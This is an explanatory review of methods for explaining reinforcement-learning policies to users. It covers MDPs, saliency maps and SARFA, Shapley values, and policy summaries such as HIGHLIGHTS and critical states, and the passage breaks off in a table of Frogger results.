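# Explaining to users how a sequential decision policy behaves across scenarios

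## What a policy is and what users need to know about it

A sequential decision policy is a rule for choosing an action in the current situation, then choosing again in the situation that results. Driving software, game-playing networks and language-model agents that use tools all run on policies. Many policies come from reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward over time as possible, and many are neural networks whose workings people cannot read directly. Explaining such a policy to a user means giving them a usable account of what it does, such as clips of its behaviour, a set of rules or a page of text. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers on the problem and finds that researchers do not agree on how to classify the methods.

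A policy in use encounters far more situations than any explanation can list. An explanation therefore has to use a sample, and users have to infer from it how the policy behaves in other situations. A user who can only repeat what the policy did in the cases shown has learned very little about it.

### A car on a track

Sequential decisions are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). Suppose a program has to drive a car round a track. At each time step the program receives the *state*, which consists of the car's speed, its position across the road and the distance to the next bend. It then takes an *action* by accelerating, braking or steering. The car's physics and the track produce the next state and a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the resulting sequence, $S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, \ldots$, a *trajectory* in *Finite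 Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning.

A decision process is Markov if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters for the future. For example, if the car's brakes fade after heavy use, the state should include brake temperature.

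*Car Racing*, a playable version of this car, is one of the standard test environments in the Gymnasium library. It provides a 96-by-96-pixel image from above, and its simpler form has five actions (do nothing, steer left, steer right, gas, brake). The car loses 0.1 points per frame and gains 1000/N points for each of the track's N tiles it visits. If it drives far off the track, it loses 100 points and the run ends. A full lap in 732 frames therefore earns 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points.

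The *policy*, written $\pi$, maps states to actions. It may be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. RL looks for a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks distant rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the car takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it in recursive form:

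$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

The value of a step is its reward plus the discounted value of the next step, averaged over the states that might follow (with probabilities $P$) and the actions the policy might take there.

In an invented example, a car is approaching a bend at high speed with 400 points left to earn on the lap. Braking takes ten extra frames, which loses one point, but keeps the car on the road, so its Q-value is 399 (with $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity). Accelerating avoids that loss but has a 10% chance of sending the car off the track, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × (−100) = 350. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore brakes, but a user couldn't tell why from the reward for that frame alone.

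Often the program receives only an *observation*, which leaves out part of the state, and the MDP becomes a partially observable one. A still picture of a road, for example, does not show how fast the car is moving, which is presumably why the designers of *Car Racing* print the true speed along the bottom of the image. Two moments that look identical to a user watching a clip may differ in something the program received but the clip left out. Conversely, if ice does not show up in the observation, the car will take an icy bend the same way it takes a dry one.

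Randomness in the policy causes a different problem, because any single action is then only one sample from the policy's distribution over actions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a music recommender that has access to millions of songs but answers 10% of requests with "The Final Countdown". Each time, the song is a good choice on its own. The fault is how often the recommender chooses it, which an explanation of a single choice cannot show.

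A policy's actions can also be defined at different levels. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask whether to define a driver's actions in terms of the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to drive. The choice matters for explanation because a policy over tyre torques has no action called "brake for the bend", so somebody has to build that description before a user can have it.

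### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

A policy's action helps to determine its next input, and training favours actions for their later effects. With a classifier that labels pictures, by contrast, the label given to one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the difference that feedback makes. Suppose a program imitates a good driver and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the driver visits. Without feedback, we would expect $T\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps. With feedback, we could expect as many as $T^2\epsilon$, because one error may carry the program into states the driver never entered, where it has not learned what to do. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that means 0.1 expected errors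 without feedback and up to 10 with it.

They then tried it in a kart-racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A human expert drove laps and a simple controller learned to copy the steering. Adding more of the expert's laps did not help. The laps were nearly all alike, and they did not teach the controller how to recover from a mistake. The falls stopped when Ross and colleagues let the learner drive, collected the states it got itself into, and had the expert supply the right steering for those. After 15 rounds the kart never fell. (How much this matters depends on how strongly the outputs feed back. In handwriting recognition, where a predicted letter merely serves as a hint for the next, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.)

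The experiment was about training, but people watching a policy can make the same mistake. Someone who has watched twenty clean laps has no basis for saying what the policy does when the car has two wheels on the grass.

Many explanation methods, including heat maps and feature scores that mark which inputs influenced an output, come from work on classifiers. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that applying such a method to a policy network may show what influenced one action but does not explain how that action serves the longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) make much the same point about language-model agents, where the explanation has to cover the whole trajectory.

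### A correct reason for one braking decision

Suppose the car brakes at 80 km/h with a bend 30 metres ahead, and the user hears that it braked "because the bend was close". This explanation is true in the sense that the car would have kept its speed had the bend been far away, but it is equally true of all three policies below.

| Rule the policy follows | 80 km/h, bend at 30 m (the case shown) | 40 km/h, bend at 30 m | 100 km/h, bend at 50 m |
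|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if the bend is within 40 m | brakes | brakes | does not brake |
| Brake if the bend is within 40 m and speed is above 60 km/h | brakes | does not brake | does not brake |
| Brake if the car would reach the bend in under 2 seconds | brakes | does not brake | brakes |

The user has a true reason but still cannot fill in the last two columns, and may not notice this. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an experiment in which people understood what explanations of machine-learning models stated and were justifiably confident about those points. They also drew conclusions about things the explanations did not state, and were overconfident in wrong answers about them. This overconfidence was greatest when the explanation listed which features were important or described the model's architecture.

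Something like the missing columns appeared in an official investigation. In May 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Zoox robotaxis that braked suddenly and were then in rear-end collisions. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), investigators analysed a set of hard-braking events that the company had selected using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, and concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injury. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. The recall letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), describes the fault by the situations that triggered it, such as a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk.

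The user of the track car lacked this kind of statement. The letter uses the phrase "driving scenarios", and from here on, a *scenario* is a group of states in which the policy takes the same action for similar reasons, even if the states look different.

### What users ask, and who is asking

People ask roughly four questions about a system like this: what will it do here, why did it do that, when does it fail, and what is its goal? Researchers have studied some of these questions more than others. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explainable RL and counted papers by what each aims to explain. The questions below restate their categories in terms of the car.

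| What the method explains | Question about the car | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did it brake at this moment? | 105 |
| One trajectory | Which moments decided how this lap ended? | 11 |
| The policy | How does it decide in general? | 192 |
| The objective | What is it aiming at? | 3 |
| The learning process | How did training make it drive this way? | 17 |

The table has no row for "When does it fail?", partly because Rachum and colleagues favour "why" questions and exclude work whose main purpose is to verify safety or summarise a policy. They still find the list inadequate for a purpose close to this report's. An explanation of one action or one lap may reflect circumstances particular to that occasion, while an explanation of the entire policy makes the hard braking difficult to pick out from everything else the car does.

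They propose to put the question to a *behaviour*, defined as any function $m$ that assigns a number to a policy. For the Zoox fault one could take a fixed collection $D$ of observations in which a motorcycle closes in from behind, and average the probability of braking over them:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[\pi(\text{brake} \mid o)\right]$$

A value near 1 means that the policy almost always brakes there. One can then ask why $m$ is high. Rachum and colleagues admit that the need to choose $D$ is a weakness. In their overtaking example, a measure built on moments when the car ahead is 20 metres away may give a misleadingly low score to a policy that overtakes just as reliably, but from 10 metres. The measure is therefore only as general as the cases chosen for it, and a poor choice will make it miss the behaviour it is meant to measure.

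The explanation a person needs depends on their role. A working group at a 2024 seminar, documented in Baier, Keane and colleagues' *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, distinguished developers from end users. A developer has to investigate decisions thoroughly and can tolerate tools that take skill to use, while an end user probably wants a high-level summary. An operator who supervises a fleet falls between the two and mostly needs to know when to step in. A motorcyclist behind a robotaxi never agreed to use the system and only wants to know whether the car is about to stop suddenly.

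Whichever question an explanation answers, we can test it by asking the user to make a prediction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) did this in a simulated search-and-rescue task with four agents and four jobs. Participants received explanations that answered "when", "why not" or "what" questions and then had to predict what the agents would do. In the "why not" trials, they read why a job had failed on one map and made their prediction on a second map, so they could not simply copy the answer from the explanation. For all three kinds of question, participants given the new explanations made significantly more correct predictions than those given a baseline.

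### Local and global explanation

A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, while a *global* explanation describes how the policy behaves over many states. Local explanations are useful after an accident. *STACHE* (2025) gives the example of a taxi agent that generally performs well but then turns into a wall. Its method determines how far the surrounding state could vary without changing the action, and what change to the state would lead to a different action. For the car, this would distinguish some of the braking rules in the table, but only for states close to the one examined.

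The seminar's working group on reinforcement learning noticed that an explanation in a sequential setting can be local in two ways, by covering few states or by covering a short stretch of time. An explanation of one braking decision is local in both. A replay of a full lap covers a long time but only the states of that lap, while an answer to "what does the car do on first sight of a bend?" covers a great many states for an instant each. Scenarios lie between two extremes that Baier and colleagues criticize in their seminar report: explanations of isolated actions, which miss the complexity of the problem, and summaries of whole policies, which are often too high-level to help.

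Local and global explanations also seem to affect people differently. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) found little research comparing them, but cites a 2020 study in which local justifications made people more satisfied with decisions at the time, while global explanations influenced their final judgements of understanding. Neither result shows whether people could predict the system better.

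Explanations also differ in where they come from. *TREX* (2026) makes the common distinction between *intrinsic* methods, which build a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree, and *post-hoc* methods, which interpret an opaque policy after training without changing it.

### Three objects of explanation

Baier and colleagues distinguish three things one might explain about such a system. The *decision sequence* comprises the actions, states and outcomes, and the factors that led to them. For the car, this includes why it braked and then steered, and what it tends to do at bends. The *algorithm* makes or learns the decisions. Explaining it would tell a technical user how the training method explored the track and how it assigned credit for a good lap to particular actions. The *environment* covers the task and the agent's model of the world, including any mismatch between that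 model and the real road.

The subject here is the decision sequence, but the other two can't be ignored entirely, because a fault in either may appear to the user as a strange action. In its account of its recall, Zoox said that the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision". That describes an error in the system's picture of the road, but the people behind the car experienced it as hard braking.

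## Marking the inputs that influenced a decision

When a self-driving car brakes hard for no visible reason, its rider will want to know what it was reacting to. *Feature attribution* methods score each input by its influence on the output. When the input is an image, the scores are usually shown as a *saliency map*, which colours each part of the image by its score. Methods built for classifiers need little adaptation to work on a policy, since the only change is that the output is the probability or Q-value of an action instead of a label.

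Saulières sorts saliency maps for policies by how they compute their scores. Perturbation methods alter part of the image and measure the change in the output. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Attention methods build a component into the network that weights regions of the image, and then display the weights. Perturbation is the easiest to apply to another person's policy because it needs only the inputs and outputs.

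### Blurring the picture piece by piece

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a perturbation method for policies that play video games. For the track car, we would record the policy's output on one frame, blur a small patch, feed the altered frame to the policy, and measure how far the output moves. We would repeat this across the frame (Greydanus and colleagues did so at every fifth pixel) and colour each patch by how far it moved the output. They blurred patches instead of painting them grey because a grey square adds its own edges and colour, which the network may react to.

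If $I$ is the original frame and $I'$ the frame with a blur at position $(i,j)$, the score is

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores that the network turns into probabilities. Their networks also estimate the expected return, so they compute a second map for that estimate. They show influence on the actions in blue and influence on the estimate in red. For a policy that uses Q-values, Iyer and colleagues proposed a simpler score in 2018, the fall in the value of the chosen action $\hat a$ when part of the state $s$ is altered to give $s'$: $Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$.

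The maps led Greydanus and colleagues to conclude that their Pong player had learned a fixed series of moves that worked because the built-in opponent always behaved the same way. The player often won with a shot that the opponent could not return, and from watching it play, they had thought it was first luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen. According to the maps, its actions before the shot depended mostly on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball.

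### Making the map specific to one action

A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is in that situation, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. A patch of the image can therefore score highly because blurring it lowers the value of every action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but the older methods mark it as important because removing it changes the value of every move. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would merely make a different bishop move more attractive.

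Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), corrects for both. It first converts the Q-values into shares that sum to 1 and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If all the Q-values fall together, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. SARFA then takes the other actions alone, computes their shares among themselves before and after the change, and measures the distance $D_{KL}$ between the two sets of shares (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The final score combines the two parts with a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

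$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose the car brakes for a bend, with made-up Q-values of 4 for braking, 3 for coasting and 2 for steering to the inside, where there is a barrier.

| Part of the image blurred | New Q-values (brake, coast, steer) | Fall in Q of braking | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
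| Bend | 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Barrier on the inside | 4, 3, 4.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The simple difference is as large for the score display as for the bend, while SARFA gives them different scores. SARFA only slightly lowers the barrier's score, which would have been 0.50 with $K = 1$. Whether the barrier belongs on the map depends on the user's question. A user asking why the car braked instead of steering needs to know about the barrier.

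SARFA is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In the earlier example, where braking was worth 399 and accelerating 350, braking's share is almost exactly 1, and a blur that cut its 49-point lead by 30 would hardly change that share. A later method, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), instead learns to produce a separate map for each available action.

A map can look sensible without depending on what the network learned. Huber and colleagues tested five perturbation methods for this problem on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. They randomised the network's layers one after another, starting with the output layer, and checked how much the maps changed. Maps from the original Greydanus method depended only weakly on the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into action values. This is a serious weakness because the maps are meant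 to explain the choice of action.

### Shapley values with two features

Altering one input at a time has a blind spot. If either of two warning signs is enough to make the car brake, hiding one changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. Let $v(C)$ be the output when only the features in the set $C$ are known. With two features, the value of feature 1 is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

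$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Suppose a car follows the rule "brake if the bend is within 40 m and speed is above 60 km/h". The car is near a bend half the time and fast half the time, independently. It is now both near and fast, so it brakes.

Before we know either input, the chance that the car brakes is 0.25. Learning that the bend is near raises this to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. If we already knew that the car was fast, learning that the bend is near would raise the chance from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The bend's value is the average of these two gains, 0.375, and by symmetry speed also gets 0.375. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.25 to 1. Under a rule that ignores speed, the bend would get 0.5 and speed would get 0. The explanation "it braked because the bend was close" fits both policies, but these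 values distinguish them.

They can do so only because the car drives in all four combinations of near or far and fast or slow. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a vehicle that follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distance to the destination, which the signs also show. Its route has two junctions, one with a right arrow and "10 miles", the other with a left arrow and "2 miles". Arrow and distance get equal credit for each turn, because either one identifies the junction and therefore the direction the vehicle will take. If the track car were always fast near bends and slow elsewhere, the bend and speed would likewise get 0.25 each under both braking rules.

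The alternative is to fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones. This gives no credit to a feature that the policy does not use, and it would distinguish the two braking rules. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this method because it may query the policy about states that cannot occur. That objection seems weak for the car, since a slow approach to a nearby bend is possible and is the sort of case a user would ask about.

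### Behaviour, performance and prediction

Before Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) published *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, researchers mostly ran standard Shapley software on a policy or on its estimates of future reward, without working out what the results meant. The 2023 paper and the 2025 framework distinguish three things a feature can contribute to.

A feature's contribution to *behaviour* is its effect on the probability of an action. Its contribution to *performance* (which the 2025 framework calls the outcome) depends on the return the policy would actually collect if it had to act without the feature in this state but saw every feature in all other states. Its contribution to *prediction* is its effect on an estimate of the return, made with or without the feature, while the policy still sees every feature.

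The road-sign vehicle shows how much these can differ. The vehicle loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, while at the second, a wrong turn leads off the map. The arrow and the distance have the same value in every case, so a single number is given for both.

| Junction | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Performance (points) | Prediction (points) |
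|---|---|---|---|
| First: right arrow, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second: left arrow, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign influences which way the vehicle turns but not the return it earns, since the other turn would have earned just as much. The sign does lower the predicted return, because it shows that the vehicle is at the start of the route, where 8 points are still to come, compared with an average of 8.5 over the two junctions. The resulting negative number does not mean that the sign hurts the vehicle.

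In noughts and crosses, an optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is zero whatever is on the board, and every square gets a prediction value of zero. The performance values, however, highlight the opponent's two marks, which the player must see to block. A feature can also harm performance. In one small grid, knowing only the vertical coordinate makes the policy more likely to move east when it should go north, so that coordinate gets a negative performance value.

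Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Beechey and colleagues computed them for Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states, and describe this as close to the feasible limit. By comparison, the *Car Racing* image has 9,216 pixels. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train networks to estimate the values for all states at once. This makes larger problems practical but introduces some error.

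### Changing the game to test the map

People rarely use a saliency map to claim only that a region influenced the output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty of them also explained the agent's behaviour, for example by saying that it had recognised some object and was acting on it. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

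Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They used versions of two Atari games that let them move objects or change the score directly, so the agent saw a proper game screen rather than a smudged one.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. One agent's saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. Shifting the bricks sideways made the tunnel less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle over as well did not restore the original pattern.

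Their second game was Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, as if the agent used it to track its position in a memorised route. They altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes affected the agent's rewards by different amounts, often because it died early. But the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original under all four, so the saliency map gave little indication of which change harmed the agent's performance most.

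The last claim was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, since they seemed brighter in the saliency maps. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relation to its saliency. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

The Amidar score experiment is the most informative because it measured the agent's rewards as well as the map. The Breakout experiment casts doubt on the claim that a bright tunnel means the agent generally aims for tunnels, but because it measured only the map, it does not show where the agent would have sent the ball. The agent may well have learned something about tunnels in one part of the wall, in which case the map was accurate and the mistake was to generalise from it. The three tests show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong, but they used one type of agent and two games,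 so they do not establish how often this happens. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them.

### What a map leaves out about the next case

A saliency map shows which parts of the input the policy is sensitive to in the current state. To predict the action in another state, a user also needs to know what change would alter the action, and in which direction. Two of the earlier braking rules use both speed and distance. When both brake, their maps could mark the same bend and speed display, even though the rules choose different actions for a faster car further from the bend. The squared score of Greydanus and colleagues also discards the sign, so the map does not show whether the marked region made braking more or less likely.

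*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a mathematical version of this objection. It considers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treat a feature in isolation when features do not interact. The standard Shapley software, SHAP, is one of them. Without strong assumptions about the training method or the data, such scores do not guarantee that a user can predict how the model would behave on changed inputs better than by random guessing, even for mildly rich classes of model. A user who already knows that the car's policy is a simple threshold on distance is therefore better able to predict its behavior, but that knowledge did not come from the scores.

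Saliency maps are better at revealing that a policy relies on something it shouldn't. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the game screen, which gave away the move an expert would make, and trained agents that came to depend on them. Non-experts could use the maps to spot these agents, and so predict that they would play badly without the hints. However, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this was the only time the 2017 study verified its maps, which was possible because the experimenters had planted the feature. Normally nobody knows the true mechanism. Maier and colleagues have therefore rebuilt the Atari console, whose workings are fully known, in a form on which gradient methods can run. This lets researchers check attribution methods, although on a console rather than a learned policy.

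### Averaging over many states

If one map covers too little, one can combine many. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average over a fixed set of 50 states. Leaving out a step that weights the network's neurons, the profile of an object $o$ is

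$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{p \in o} R_p(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of states and $R_p(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ in state $x$. This makes it harder to build a story on one striking frame, and it allows comparisons between agents or between stages of training. Beylier and colleagues still say that a profile cannot establish whether the policy actually uses an object, so they pair it with tests of behaviour, such as recolouring the bricks in Breakout. (Another way to cover more states, which Huber (2024) develops in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is to lay saliency maps over video clips of selected moments.)

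Averaging a feature's importance across states hides the situations in which it matters. Suppose that seeing pedestrians is worth 50 points in the 1% of states that contain them, and that seeing road markings is worth 1 point in every state. On average, pedestrians then count half as much as markings. The profile of Beylier and colleagues also requires every state in the set to contain all the objects under study, so a set used to study pedestrians would include no empty roads.

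Beechey and colleagues prove in the 2025 framework that a feature's Shapley values of behaviour, which measure its contribution to the probability of an action, always average to zero when states are weighted by how often the policy visits them. In the road-sign example, the arrow adds 0.25 to the probability that the vehicle turns right at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 at the second, because each value measures a departure from the vehicle's average behaviour. Averaging absolute values would avoid this cancellation, but users could no longer see whether the feature raised or lowered the action's probability.

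Performance values need not cancel out. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues hide a coordinate from the policy in every state of a small grid and find that the horizontal coordinate contributes 1.43 points to the return and the vertical coordinate 0.64. A designer could use these figures to decide which sensor to improve, but they do not show which way the policy will move from a given square.

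The proof applies to the full mix of visited states, and Beechey and colleagues leave open whether other selections of states would be more informative. For example, if one averaged only over moments when a motorcycle is closing in from behind, the contributions to braking would not necessarily cancel, but someone would first have to know that those moments belong together.

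## Choosing which moments of behaviour to show

Another way to explain a policy is to let users watch it act. A full recording is rarely practical, since a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour and viewers may miss the few seconds that matter. A *policy summary* is a small selection of behaviour meant to convey the whole policy, and the main problem is choosing which moments to include.

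### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the states in which the choice of action makes the most difference. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, for example, while missing a turn in a city may cost nothing if the next turn is just as good. They measure a state's importance by the gap between its largest and smallest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

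The algorithm runs the policy in simulation and computes this score at every step. It keeps a short list of the highest-scoring states, and a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one on the list if its score is higher. It saves a clip for each listed state because a single frame gives little context. In the experiments, it ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps, each with 29 steps before the important state and 10 after it. It skips the 50 states after each selection to prevent overlaps, so it can miss a more important state that comes soon after a selected one.

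If the most important states are all alike, the summary will be repetitive. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and keeps whichever has the higher importance score. Suppose hairpin bends on the car's track score between 60 and 70 and a patch of oil scores 40. Once the oil patch is in the summary, new hairpins will normally replace only other hairpins. But if hairpins already fill the summary when the car first reaches the oil, the oil patch will be left out because it scores lower than all of them.

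Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three programs that play Ms. Pac-Man. The programs had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two programs at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly selected clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best program with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early and viewers expected it to get caught.

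In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were better than HIGHLIGHTS summaries at helping participants tell the two weaker programs apart, which was the hardest comparison. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest program included a clip of a ghost eating Pac-Man, which participants often mentioned. The two methods did not differ significantly on the other pairs.

In the second experiment, people chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think they have seen enough because they do not know what is missing. Participants also only had to choose the better program, which a viewer can do correctly without being able to predict what either program would do in a new position.

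### What makes a state important

The formula for importance affects which clips the user sees. Suppose the car can brake, coast or accelerate, and compare two states:

| State | Q-values (brake, coast, accelerate) | Largest minus smallest | Largest minus second-largest | Largest minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| B | 10, 4, 3 | 7 | 6 | 4.3 |

In state A, braking and coasting are both fine and only accelerating would be a disaster. In state B, braking is much better than any other action. HIGHLIGHTS ranks A first because it scores a state by subtracting the smallest Q-value from the largest. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this score may make little sense when there are many actions, because the worst one would never be a realistic option for the policy. A later version subtracts the second-largest Q-value instead, so it ranks B first. *I Don't Think So*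 (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses this version as its baseline.

The later version can miss important moments when the two best actions are equally good. If a car can avoid an obstacle equally well by swerving left or right but will crash if it goes straight on, the Q-values might be 10, 10 and 0. The gap between the best two is zero, so the clip would be left out, although most users would want to see it.

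### Critical states and when to take control

The last column of the table comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a state *critical* if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a) > t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a chosen threshold. They also give a definition that does not need Q-values, under which a state is critical if the *entropy* of the policy's action probabilities is low, meaning that the policy strongly favours a few actions. This definition only works if the policy acts more randomly when the choice matters less. Ordinary training can produce a policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards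 randomness, and they still found the Q-value definition more reliable.

Showing users the states that a policy treats as critical, and what it does in them, is meant to help them decide whether to deploy the policy and when to take over from it. If a self-driving car treats an empty crosswalk as critical, or does the wrong thing at a red light, the user may refuse to ride in it. The user can also look for situations missing from the examples. If none of them shows a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the user should be ready to take control when that happens.

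In the first experiment, 72 people judged a program that plays Pong. Some saw a set of critical states without faults, some saw a set with one planted fault, and a control group read only that the policy won 95% of its games. Seeing the policy take a wrong action significantly lowered people's trust in it, but a missing critical state did not. Almost half of those who saw the faultless set chose to take control in a critical state, even though they had seen the policy handle similar ones correctly.

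The second experiment used two neural networks that steer a simulated car along a highway. The better one crashed once every 700 steps and the weaker one once every 640, but the weaker one also failed in some simple traffic situations. For each network, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps, took the most critical 10%, grouped them into ten clusters by the network's internal features, and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Sixty people saw either these critical states, a selection of random states or a one-minute recording.

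People who had seen the critical states took control significantly more often from the weaker network, while the other two groups did not distinguish between the networks. The test pools seven critical situations, so it does not show that people took over in the situations where the weaker network fails. Their stated trust in the two networks did not differ significantly.

The advice to look for gaps is hard to follow with only ten examples, because the user cannot tell why a situation is missing. The policy may not treat it as critical, it may never have come up in the 10,000 recorded steps, or a more critical state from the same cluster may have been shown instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on users to generalise correctly about what else the policy treats as critical.

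### Common, rare, good and bad moments

A summary made only of high-stakes decisions does not show what the policy usually does. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select moments on several other grounds:

- how often the agent visited the state
- how evenly it spread its choices over the actions there, as a sign of uncertainty
- whether the state is a local maximum or minimum, meaning that its value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that can follow it
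- whether it lies on the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows the agent getting out of trouble

Sequeira and Gervasio tested 11 types of summary on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and hops across a river on logs. One agent played well. A second saw cars from so far away that it hesitated at the road and often ran out of moves. A third had received such a large penalty for drowning that it never entered the river. The analysis covered 77 people, each of whom watched six types of summary and said where each agent needed practice. Sequeira and Gervasio scored the difference between these answers and where the agents actually died, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

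| Clips shown | Good player | Far-sighted player | Water-fearing player |
|---|---|---|---|
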